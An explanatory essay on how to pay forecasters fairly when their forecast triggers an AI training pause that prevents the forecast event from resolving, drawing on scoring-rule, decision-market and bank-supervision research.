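# How to reward forecasters when acting on their forecast stops it from resolving

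## Why a pause can leave a forecast without an outcome

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event, such as 70% for rain tomorrow or 5% for a treaty lapsing this year. Governments, companies and research groups collect these forecasts from panels and usually judge a panel by comparing its forecasts with what happened. A sponsor can also pay forecasters based on that comparison, which gives them a reason to work hard and report what they really think.

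Paying forecasters for accuracy becomes difficult when somebody acts on their forecast. Suppose a group of AI developers promises to stop training new systems if a panel puts the risk of a serious accident above a certain level. The panel's estimate exceeds that level, training stops, and no accident follows. The pause may have prevented a disaster or stopped useful work for nothing. Because no accident happens in either case, whoever promised to pay the panel for accuracy has no outcome to score its forecast against.

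Public policy in general has this problem. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, observe that questions about a policy's causal effect can rarely be resolved. Without a resolution, organisers of forecasting tournaments lose the measure they use to identify skilled forecasters and reward effort.

### The running example

Suppose a hundred forecasters each estimate the probability that a defined AI-caused harm will occur within twelve months if developers keep training their most capable systems. The organiser combines their answers into one figure, such as the median. If that figure is 25% or more, the developers pause training for those twelve months; otherwise they continue. The *trigger* is the 25% level, and the *target event* is the harm, forecast on the condition that there is no pause.

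Defining the incident involves more than setting its severity. For severity, the organiser could borrow a threshold from the computer scientist Stephen Casper. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he describes a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) gives the example of a biological incident linked to a hypothetical future OpenAI model. He specifies the condition (the company deploys the model by a certain date without enhanced biosecurity safeguards), the death toll (at least a million), the deadline and the geographical scope. He also specifies the model's causal role, requiring that access to it be a substantial contributing factor or one without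 which the incident would not have happened.

Forecasters can also misread the condition "if training continues." In the running example, training continues exactly when the pooled forecast stays under 25%. A forecaster who considers only futures where training actually continues is therefore considering futures in which a hundred informed people were fairly calm, and will probably give a lower number than the developers need. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates. Governments are most likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even while being certain that masks save lives. They recommend asking about the policy as if it took effect immediately, with everything else held equal. The hundred forecasters should likewise assume that training continues from today, whatever the panel reports.

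*Resolution* is the official finding of whether a forecast event happened, and forecasters are paid only after it. On Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, administrators resolve each yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. A question is Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and *Annulled* if the facts are clear but an assumption of the question failed. Annulled questions include every conditional question whose condition was not met. Metaculus does not score Ambiguous or Annulled questions or count them in its competitions.

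One annulled question was about pausing AI. Metaculus asked whether anyone would pause the training of a large language model because of a dangerous capability, once on the condition that a model passed "ARA" before 2025 and once on the condition that none did. (ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.) The 28 forecasters gave 3% for the first branch and 1% for the second. No model passed, so Metaculus resolved the second branch as No and annulled the first, which left no outcome to check the 3% forecast against.

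In that case the condition failed for reasons unrelated to the forecasters, whereas in the running example the panel's own forecast makes it fail when the panel is most worried.

### How a proper scoring rule pays for honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. An obvious formula can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the true chance is about 17%. Under this rule, a forecaster who reports 17% can expect a score of about 0.72, while one who reports 5% can expect 0.80.

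A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

The running example uses the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, it appears as a penalty, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the review classes it as strictly proper. Subtracting the penalty from 1 turns it into a reward:

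reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Each point is worth $1,000. A forecaster who believes the probability of harm is 30% and reports 30% earns 0.51 points if the harm occurs and 0.91 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. If the same forecaster reports 20%, the scores are 0.36 and 0.96, and the expected score is 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.78.

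| Report | Payment if harm occurs | Payment if no harm occurs | Expected payment at a belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $360 | $960 | $780 |
| 30% | $510 | $910 | $790 |
| 40% | $640 | $840 | $780 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 | $750 |

The pattern holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected reward is highest when p equals q.

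That last term is also all that a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting, and it is small. Misreporting by ten percentage points costs an expected $10, and misreporting by one point costs ten cents. This is enough to encourage honest reporting from people who have no other reason to prefer one answer, but it may not be enough for someone who gains or loses from the pause itself.

The calculation also assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives a counterexample in which an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25, while a report of 50% pays 75 either way. Someone who dislikes risk enough will take the certain 75. On the panel, such a person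 would move their report towards 50%, so someone who privately believes 20% could report a number above a 25% trigger. Smaller stakes per question would reduce this problem but also weaken the incentive to put in effort.

### Untouched, postponed or prevented

The organiser needs y to work out any of these payments. Whether the organiser can find y after acting on a forecast depends on how the action affects the event.

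If forecasters give a 60% chance that a river will top its banks and the town evacuates, the evacuation does not affect the river, so the organiser can still read the gauge and pay the forecasters. A forecast of drownings would be different, because evacuating can change how many people drown. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) makes the same distinction. Prediction markets, where people trade on future events, suit cases in which the outcome does not depend on the action chosen. When the outcome does depend on the action, the options not taken become counterfactual, and no strictly proper scoring rule can evaluate a forecast about them.

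An action can also postpone the event. Suppose the pause lasts its twelve months, training resumes, and the harm arrives in month fourteen. That doesn't justify extending the deadline and resolving the question as Yes, because the system that did the damage came out of a training run that started a year late, perhaps with better safeguards or more powerful chips. The panel forecast a different year under different conditions, so the late harm is at best weak evidence of what would have happened without the pause.

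Or the action prevents the event altogether, and then there is not even a hint.

AI harms can fall under any of these headings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster from AI development isn't fixed but depends on people's choices. If he is right, the risk from future systems is quite unlike the river. Some harm, though, would come from systems that already exist. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects a very large AI-enabled attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. A pause in training does nothing about models people have already downloaded, so it would change little for harms of that sort, and the organiser could score the forecast in the ordinary way.

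Whoever drafts the question therefore has to trade relevance to the pause decision against the ability to score the forecast afterward. A loose question ("will any AI system contribute to such an incident?") can still be partly scored after a pause, because it includes harms that the pause cannot affect. A strict question, with a causal clause like Abaluck's that ties the harm to the systems still in training, is more useful for deciding whether to pause, but a pause would leave it without an outcome.

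If a pause works completely, a year without harm is no evidence for or against the alarm that prompted it. Suppose an outsider thinks the alarm is equally likely to have been correct or false, and that continued training would have led to harm with a probability of 40% if the alarm was correct and 2% if it was false. With the pause, a harmless year was certain in either case, so the outsider has no reason to move from 50%. Had training continued, a harmless year would have had a probability of 60% if the alarm was correct and 98% if it was false. Seeing one would then have lowered the outsider's confidence in the alarm to about 38%, while harm would have raised it to about 95%.

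Even if training continues, one year's outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Proper scoring rules can handle this because they only have to reward forecasters correctly on average, but they fail when a pause makes the observed outcome equally likely whoever was right. Resolving the question as No because no harm occurred would reward forecasters who gave low probabilities of harm, even though the pause produced the result. Forecasters who expected this would have reason to change their reports.

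### What sets off AI pauses at present

Developers' promises to pause mostly depend on what a system can do. They usually take the form of if-then commitments, which *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes as promises to halt development or deployment if a model has capability X, until mitigations Y are in place. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies commit developers to test whether their models are approaching capability thresholds, add safeguards when they are, and halt under stated conditions if the safeguards are insufficient. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds being used in the same way.

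*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a summary from 2025, lists forecasting among the methods in Anthropic's capability assessments, along with threat modelling and practical tests. But no developer's policy and no law of 2025 or 2026 appears to require a pause when a forecast of harm passes a set level. This is uncertain, because summaries of long policies can miss a clause. Such a rule would be surprising in American or Chinese law, since both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* in November 2026.

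The pauses of 2026 fit the same pattern, though Anthropic's is a partial exception. OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models. The Harvard Gazette gives safety concerns as the reason, in a year when agents from four AI companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. Anthropic moved the start of its next flagship model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen cybersecurity and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, and no credible worry about one, prompted the delay. He presented it as holding to a higher standard, and no panel's forecast seems to have prompted it either.

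That delay was also mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. A pause that small would hardly affect anyone's twelve-month forecast, but the scoring problem grows as pauses become more effective.

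Amodei's proposals for legislation do not change the trigger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a model that reaches a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. Amodei would also let the government block training runs that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public", but he attaches no probability to that phrase. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls because risk assessment is immature. A numerical forecast would at least make the disagreement explicit.

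Abaluck's June 2026 proposal, which no government has adopted, is the closest thing to a forecast trigger. He argues that capability tests may be poor measures of danger, or may detect it only after a dangerous transition. In his scheme, an outside body runs a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models estimate the probability of particular disasters over one, three, six and twelve months if current work continues. If the probability is high enough, the regulator intervenes, most naturally with a pause, which ends once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck doesn't set the threshold, though he treats a 10% chance of extinction within a year as clearly above it.

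He would test the forecasting models on events that resolve often, such as model release dates and benchmark results, and compare them with human forecasters. That could show whether the models forecast well in general. But the forecast that led to the pause would still have no outcome. Later forecasts about what would happen if work resumed would also have no outcome while the pause lasted.

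## What ordinary scoring rewards when the pause cancels the outcome

When a pause cancels the outcome, the organiser still has to decide what to pay the forecasters. The organiser could count the harmless year as a No, annul the question and pay nothing, or annul it and pay a fixed fee. Forecasters will know this choice in advance, so it affects what they report.

Suppose for now that one forecaster replaces the panel, and her report alone decides whether developers pause. She believes harm has probability q if training continues and is sure a pause would prevent it. She has no stake in the pause and wants the highest average payment. Her score is still 1 minus the squared error, and each point pays $1,000.

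### Three ways to settle with the forecaster

If the organiser resolves the question as No after a pause, a report p of 25% or more earns 1 − p² with certainty. This falls as p rises, so the highest-paying report that still triggers the pause is exactly 25%, which earns 0.9375, or $937.50.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects only 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 from an honest report. She gains $27.50 by reporting 25% instead, and developers stop work that she thinks is well below the agreed danger level. The two reports pay the same on average when her belief q satisfies q(1 − q) = 0.0625, which is at about 6.7%, and anyone with a higher belief prefers to trigger the pause. Lowering the trigger to 10% makes this worse, because the certain payment would be 0.99 and anyone who believed more than about 1% would prefer the pause.

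Developers would also learn very little from the report. Someone who believes 7% and someone who believes 90% would both say 25%, since an honest report of 90% would earn only $190.

If the organiser annuls the question and pays nothing, the forecaster has the opposite incentive. If she believes the probability is 30%, an honest report triggers the pause and earns her nothing. A report just under 25% lets training continue, so the question resolves and her expected score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.05² = 0.7875, or $787.50. Even if she were certain of disaster, she would earn about $437 by reporting 24.9%. A forecaster who cares only about her payment will therefore never trigger a pause under this rule, whatever she believes.

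That result depends on how the payment for an annulled question compares with the payments for resolved ones. Suppose the organiser pays $1,000 in advance and later deducts the squared error, with no deduction if the question is annulled. Payments on resolved questions are the same as before, but a forecaster who triggers the pause now keeps the full $1,000, so anyone with any doubt about the outcome would trigger it.

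Somewhere between $0 and $1,000 there should be a fee that pushes her neither way. To find it, compare what she can expect on each side of the trigger. If she believes less than 25% and reports honestly, she expects

1 − q(1 − q).

If she believes more than 25% but wants to avoid the pause, her best report is as close to 25% as she can get, and she expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (0.25 − q)² = 0.9375 − 0.5q.

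Both expressions equal 0.8125 when the forecaster's belief q is 25%, and both fall as q rises towards and past that point. If the organiser pays a flat $812.50 after a pause, a forecaster who puts the risk below 25% expects to earn more from an honest report than from the fee. If she puts the risk above 25%, she expects to earn more from the fee than from any report below the trigger. She therefore triggers the pause exactly when she believes the risk is above the agreed level.

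| Belief | Best report if a pause counts as No | Best report if a pause pays nothing | Best report if a pause pays $812.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, expecting $952.50 | 5%, expecting $952.50 | 5%, expecting $952.50 |
| 10% | 25%, earning $937.50 | 10%, expecting $910 | 10%, expecting $910 |
| 20% | 25%, earning $937.50 | 20%, expecting $840 | 20%, expecting $840 |
| 30% | 25%, earning $937.50 | just under 25%, expecting $787.50 | anything from 25% up, earning $812.50 |
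| 60% | 25%, earning $937.50 | just under 25%, expecting $637.50 | anything from 25% up, earning $812.50 |

We can see this geometrically with a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also uses. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex curve when plotted against her belief q. The expected score from any fixed report is a straight line that touches the curve where her belief equals the report. The line for a report of 25% is 0.9375 − 0.5q, which slopes downward, so it drops below the flat fee as soon as her belief passes the trigger.

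For a trigger above 50%, the line slopes upward and setting the fee the same way backfires. With a trigger of 60%, the fee would be $760. A forecaster who believed 55% would expect only $752.50 from reporting honestly, so they would trigger the pause to collect the fee. One who believed 70% could expect $780 by reporting just under 60%, which would avoid the pause.

The slope also determines how much she loses by choosing the wrong side. At a belief of 30%, she loses only $25 by avoiding the pause. The organiser can increase that loss by adding a $1,000 bonus whenever training continues and no harm occurs. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't change which report is best among those that let training continue. The matching fee becomes $1,562.50, and she now loses $75 by avoiding the pause at a belief of 30%. A large enough bonus would also make the fee work for triggers above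 50%. Both uses of the bonus require a larger budget.

No fee can reward precision above the trigger, though, because after a pause the organiser has nothing to check the report against. If a report of 60% earned more than one of 30%, everyone who triggered the pause would say 60%. Equal payment removes that temptation, but a forecaster then earns the same whether she thinks carefully about 30% versus 80% or picks a number at random. This is a serious loss if developers want to use the forecast to decide how long or how strict the pause should be. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) report in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that, in general, when a fixed rule turns forecasts into a decision, no scoring rule always makes honest reporting the best strategy. Their remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance.

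The flat fee also relies on the forecaster being indifferent to risk. At a belief of 20%, the safest report that avoids the pause is just under 25%. It pays about $937.50 if the harm does not occur and $437.50 if it does, for an average of $837.50. Someone willing to give up $25 to avoid that gamble will take the certain $812.50 and trigger a pause that she considers unnecessary. Someone with the same belief who would gain more than $27.50 from the pause itself will also trigger it.

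Telling a panel of a hundred forecasters to assume that training continues isn't enough, because the organiser will score them only if the pooled figure stays under 25%. Suppose one forecaster's own evidence points to 30%, but she would lower her estimate to 22% if she learned that most of the others were below 25%. Whenever her report won't determine whether training pauses, reporting 22% gives her the best expected score. If many forecasters reason this way, the pooled figure can stay under 25% even when their combined evidence would have justified a pause.

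### A question with no consistent answer

All of these difficulties come from asking about a world without a pause. The organiser could drop that condition and ask whether the harm will occur within twelve months, with or without a pause. That question always resolves, but there may be no answer that a forecaster would still believe after giving it.

Suppose a forecast of 25% or more triggers a pause in training, and everyone agrees that the risk is 30% without a pause and 1% with one. If a forecaster reports 30%, training pauses and the risk falls to 1%. If she reports 1%, training continues and the risk is 30%. No report can match the risk it produces, because any report below 25% leaves the risk at 30% and any other report lowers it to 1%.

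Oesterheld and colleagues call a report a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's belief after she has made it. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern speculated in 1928 that reactions to public forecasts would inevitably make them wrong, and two papers from 1954 proved him mistaken by showing that self-fulfilling forecasts can exist. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point when the outcome's probability responds continuously to the forecast. But a trigger makes the risk jump from 30% to 1% at a single threshold, so no report is a fixed point.

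Developers could respond gradually. Suppose they start holding back when the forecast reaches 20%, hold back more as it rises, and pause fully at 30%, so that the risk falls in a straight line from 30% to 1% over that range. A forecast of about 22.6% is then consistent, because the restrictions it triggers leave a risk of about 22.6%.

The quadratic rule gives the forecaster no reason to make the consistent report, which has an expected score of about 0.825. A report of 30% triggers the full pause and has an expected score of 0.906, even though she knows that the risk will then be 1%. She earns $81 more with the 30% report because the pause makes the outcome nearly certain, and nearly certain outcomes are easier to score well on.

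This problem extends beyond the chosen numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only consistent report is not the highest-scoring one, and that under fairly mild conditions the two almost never coincide. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a consistent one, but only if there is a limit to how sharply the outcome responds to the report. A trigger can't meet that condition, though a gradual response can.

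Some questions have more than one consistent answer. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each produce the risk they state. Even a perfectly consistent forecaster would therefore be choosing how likely the bank run should be.

### Market prices that regulators act on

Bank supervisors face a similar problem when they use market prices to decide whether to step in. Traders may know things about a bank that its supervisor doesn't, so a falling share price may be a useful warning. But traders also anticipate the supervisor's response, and a likely rescue raises the price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, work out when a supervisor can still learn from prices.

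Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and a rescue adds $20 a share. Traders know each bank's condition exactly. Shares in a troubled bank that would be worth $40 without a rescue will trade at $60 because traders expect one, and shares in a sound bank worth $60 will also trade at $60. The supervisor can't tell from the price alone which bank to rescue.

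The supervisor can still make the right choice with a good enough estimate from another source. In the model, an estimate that is always within less than $10 of the true value can separate a $40 bank from a $60 one. But if the maximum error is only slightly under $10, the supervisor can still misread the market and rescue too many banks when using share prices, or too few when using debt prices.

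With a larger error, no set of prices is consistent. This is easiest to see when the supervisor has no other information. If two banks in different condition had the same price, the supervisor would treat them alike, so they would end up worth different amounts and traders would not price them the same. If every condition had its own price, the supervisor would know exactly which banks to rescue, and rescuing them would bring the $40 bank and the $60 bank back to the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, with dealers refusing to quote prices for some banks because they expect to lose money.

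They also consider a supervisor who commits in advance to act on the price alone, which is close to what developers do when they accept a 25% trigger. This commitment ensures that consistent prices exist, but the supervisor then has to rescue some banks that don't need it, or abandon some that do, over a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of the rescue. That range is $20 in the example.

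Bond and colleagues find that a better solution is to add a second market, where traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the supervisor intervenes. If a bank's share price is $60 and the contract trades near $1, the bank is in trouble and traders expect the supervisor to rescue it, whereas the same share price with a contract price near zero means the bank is sound. This works no matter how poor the supervisor's own information is, as long as everyone can verify whether the supervisor intervened.

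It would be less useful for an AI pause. Their model assumes that a weaker bank is still worth less than a stronger one after both are rescued. After a fully effective pause, a contract that pays out if harm occurs would trade near zero whether the original risk was 30% or 80%. The two prices together would show that traders expected a pause, but not how likely they thought harm was without one.

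Some evidence suggests that real prices behave as the model predicts. Bond and colleagues cite research showing that the price of a weak bank's debt rises when the bank receives an unexpectedly poor examination rating. This is consistent with traders expecting supervisors to step in, but it doesn't show that supervisors then drew the wrong conclusion from the price.

In a preliminary draft, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (2009), Bond and Goldstein argue that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know once a government starts learning from prices. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) continues that project, examining how the prospect of intervention affects the way markets combine information.

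Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, adds people who trade for reasons unrelated to a bank's health, such as needing cash. For prices to remain informative, he finds, the asset's value must still rise steadily as the news improves (or fall steadily, if the asset pays out on bad news) once traders have allowed for the policymaker's reaction. A contract that pays $1 if the AI harm occurs fails this condition at the trigger, because it is worth 24 cents when the risk is 24% and about one cent when the risk is 30%.

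Siemroth also finds that unrelated trading can sometimes restore informative prices, because it hides part of what informed traders know, so they can still profit from acting on it. But when the policymaker also has private information, policies with a large effect on asset values tend to make prices less informative. Siemroth concludes that market-based policy works better for mild interventions, and a pause in training is not mild. His companion paper, *When Can Decision Makers Learn from Financial Market Prices?* (2021), derives the condition under which prices reveal everything traders know, and finds that some companies' internal prediction markets are badly designed.

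Traders in all these models still get paid based on what their asset is worth after the intervention. The panel's position is harder because a pause also cancels the outcome.

### Who would still gather the evidence

So far we have assumed that the forecaster already has a belief and only has to decide whether to report it. But forming a good belief takes work, and she may do less of it if she expects someone to intervene.

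*Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models a forecaster who can buy more precise evidence before predicting something like inflation. A policymaker has separate evidence and acts to push the outcome back towards a target. If the policymaker is well informed and responds strongly, inflation ends up near the target whatever was happening in the economy. The forecaster can then predict the target and be nearly right without doing any research.

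In the model, precision is the inverse of variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty. The forecaster chooses the precision k of the evidence to minimise

(1 − μH)² / (t + k) + C(k).

Here t is the precision of public information and C(k) is the cost of the research. μ is the average strength of the policymaker's response, where 1 means an attempt at full correction. H is the weight the policymaker gives to private evidence, equal to h/(t + h) if that evidence has precision h. The first term is the part of the expected error that research can reduce. Without intervention, μ is zero and the term is 1/(t + k). Intervention multiplies it by (1 − μH)², so research is worth less whenever that factor is below 1.

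Nieto-Barthaburu gives an example in which t, h and μ all equal 1 and each unit of precision costs 0.5. Without intervention, the first small amount of research reduces the expected error at a rate of 1 per unit of precision. This is twice the cost, and the forecaster buys √2 − 1, or about 0.41, units. With intervention, H is one half, so the factor is a quarter and the initial rate falls to 0.25. This is below the cost of 0.5, so the forecaster buys no precision and relies on public information.

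Intervention doesn't always have this effect. A policymaker who reinforces a trend, or who overreacts badly enough, makes the outcome more variable and research more valuable. Nieto-Barthaburu thinks the discouraging case is plausible for inflation, and cites an earlier finding that professional forecasters' predictions of growth and inflation differ very little at short horizons. This fits the model, but good public statistics could produce the same pattern even if forecasters worked just as hard. The model's policymaker also never looks at the forecast, so the model leaves out what matters most here, which is intervention in response to the forecast.

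When the forecast decides the action, the flat fee makes the value of research depend on the forecaster's starting belief. Suppose some research will move her belief by 15 percentage points, with equal chances of up and down. Under ordinary quadratic scoring with no pause, it raises her expected payment by $22.50 wherever she starts. With the trigger and the $812.50 fee, the research is worth $48.75 if she starts at 25%, because she can let the organiser score her if her belief falls to 10% and take the fee if it rises to 40%. If she starts at 50%, the research is worth nothing to her, because she triggers the pause and earns the fee whether she ends up at 35% or 65%.

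The fee therefore pays quite well for finding out whether the risk is above or below 25%, but stops paying once a forecaster is confident that it is above. That may be acceptable if developers only need a yes or no, but it is a poor arrangement if they most need to see the evidence held by the most worried forecasters.

### A track record without the alarms

An organiser who can't score the forecast that caused a pause might judge the panel by its other forecasts. Developers may feel safe trusting a panel on a question that reached the trigger if it has done well on dozens that didn't. But the panel's own forecasts determine which questions enter that record.

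Suppose a panel answers 100 questions from different years or about different systems, of which 80 concern safe situations with a 2% risk and 20 concern dangerous ones with a 40% risk. One forecaster can tell them apart and reports 2% or 40% accordingly. Another can't and always says 2%. The rest of the panel recognises the dangerous cases, so developers pause and the organiser annuls those 20 questions. Both forecasters gave the same answers on the remaining 80, so their records are identical. If the organiser could have scored all 100, the skilled forecaster would have expected to earn about $29 more per question. The records don't show the ability to tell dangerous situations from safe ones, which is the skill developers need from a panel.

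The record can also make an unbiased panel appear to underestimate risk. Suppose the true risk is 24% on every question, and the panel reports 14% half the time and 34% the other half. Each forecast of 34% leads to a pause, which annuls the question. The remaining questions all have a forecast of 14%, and harm follows in about 24% of them. An auditor would conclude that the panel underestimates risk by ten points and might add ten points to its future forecasts. That would correct the forecasts of 14% but raise those of 34% to 44%, even further from the true risk. The auditor couldn't detect this error from the record, because every question with a forecast of 34% was annulled.

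Even a complete record can mislead if policymakers respond to forecasts. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examine the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. A standard test measures how much actual inflation moves with the forecasts, and a slope of one means they move one for one. The slope stayed near one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, fell well below zero by the mid-2000s, and was indistinguishable from zero in roughly the last quarter of a sample that ended in 2019. Other economists had read similar results as a sign that the staff had stopped forecasting rationally.

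Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer another explanation. A forecaster who isn't sure how strongly the committee will react knows that an alarming forecast may provoke a large and unpredictable response. Moving the forecast towards the committee's target makes the response, and so the outcome, easier to predict. In their model, a forecaster who wants only to minimise squared error will accept some bias to get that predictability. Suppose inflation would reach 6% without action, the target is 2%, and the strength of the response has a standard deviation of 0.4, where a strength of 1 is full correction. The best forecast is then, on average, 0.8 percentage points lower than the inflation that follows.

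They don't claim that this is the only reason for the Federal Reserve's results, and a yes-or-no forecast with a fixed trigger differs from their model in many ways. But the bias in their model disappears when the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react. To learn anything from a panel's past errors, an organiser should therefore find out what its members had expected developers to do, including whether they believed developers would keep their promise to pause.

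## Leaving the pause to chance in a few cases so that outcomes can be scored

Suppose developers kept training after one in twenty of the panel's alarms, chosen at random. The organiser could then check a few of the high forecasts against outcomes and pay for their accuracy. The payment formula needs one adjustment, which researchers worked out while studying decision markets.

### Why a fixed rule rewards lying

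The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 as a way to choose between options. A company opens a market for each option, and traders in that market forecast what will happen if the company chooses that option. The company takes the option with the best predicted outcome, scores the forecasts about it and voids the rest. Each trader changes a shared forecast and earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one before it.

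*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and market forecasts put solar's chance of profit at two-thirds and wind's at two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports both chances truthfully, the company picks wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she instead tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. At the running example's rates, the lie is worth about $111 to her, and the company gets the worse investment. Othman and Sandholm first pointed out this problem in 2010.

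Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market, whatever scoring formula it uses, can make honesty the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except an option that the company is certain to reject. That option's outcome will never be observed, so both forecasters expect the same average reward from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

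### Dividing the score by the chance of seeing an outcome

In the running example, developers could promise to draw lots whenever the pooled forecast reaches 25%, with a 95% chance of pausing and a 5% chance of continuing to train. Below 25%, they would keep training. They don't need to pause at random below 25%, because the organiser only asks what would happen without a pause.

The organiser then needs a *decision scoring rule*, which takes into account how likely the chosen action was as well as the forecast and the outcome. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, build one by dividing an ordinary proper score by that probability. If d is the chance that training continues, the payment is

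(1 − (p − y)²) / d if training continues, and 0 if it pauses.

A forecaster who believes the probability of harm is q and reports p therefore expects

d × [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²] / d = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The chance d cancels out, leaving the expected payment she would have had if developers never paused. Reporting q is still best.

Suppose she believes 30%, reports it, and the panel raises the alarm. Nineteen times in twenty, training pauses and she gets nothing. Otherwise training continues, and she gets 0.51 / 0.05 = 10.2 points if harm occurs and 0.91 / 0.05 = 18.2 if it doesn't, which averages 15.8 points, or $15,800. Because this happens one time in twenty, her expected payment is still $790.

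Chen and colleagues compare the organiser to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. But if the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked them all.

Unlike a flat fee, this payment rewards precision above the trigger. Someone who believes 60% loses $90 on average by reporting 30% instead. Forecasters don't need to know d. Wang and Pfeiffer note that forecasters only have to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen, so developers can set the odds after seeing the forecasts.

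### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Dividing by d also deals with the difference between a forecast conditional on a policy and the policy's effect, which Karger and colleagues illustrate with a mask-mandate example.

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose outbreaks are equally likely to be severe or mild. A severe one kills 100 people per 100,000 without a mandate and 80 with one, and a mild one kills 20 without and 16 with, so mandates cut deaths by a fifth in both cases. But if governments impose them in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones, deaths average 73.6 per 100,000 with a mandate and 28 without. These are the correct answers to the two conditional questions, yet subtracting one from the other suggests that mandates kill about 46 people per 100,000.

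If governments tossed a coin instead, outbreaks with and without mandates would start out equally severe on average. The correct forecasts would be 48 and 60, and the difference of 12 would be the number of lives a mandate saves. Telling forecasters to assume that a policy starts immediately makes the question clear, but randomising is what produces outcomes to score their forecasts against.

On the panel, the same gap led a forecaster whose own evidence pointed to 30% to report 22%, because the organiser would score her only if most of the others were below the trigger. Suppose she would say 38% if most were above it, and thinks the two cases equally likely. If drawing lots allows one in twenty of the cases above the trigger to be scored, but the payment isn't adjusted, her best report rises only to about 22.8%. Dividing the payment in those cases by the 5% chance of being scored gives them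 their full weight again, and her best report becomes 30%.

The question also has to specify how long training continues. Karger and colleagues warn that a forecast with no policy specified includes some chance that the policy is adopted later. Developers randomly exempted from the pause might still pause in month three because something alarmed them, and the cases that ran for the full year would then again be the less alarming ones. To avoid this, developers would have to commit to training for all twelve months.

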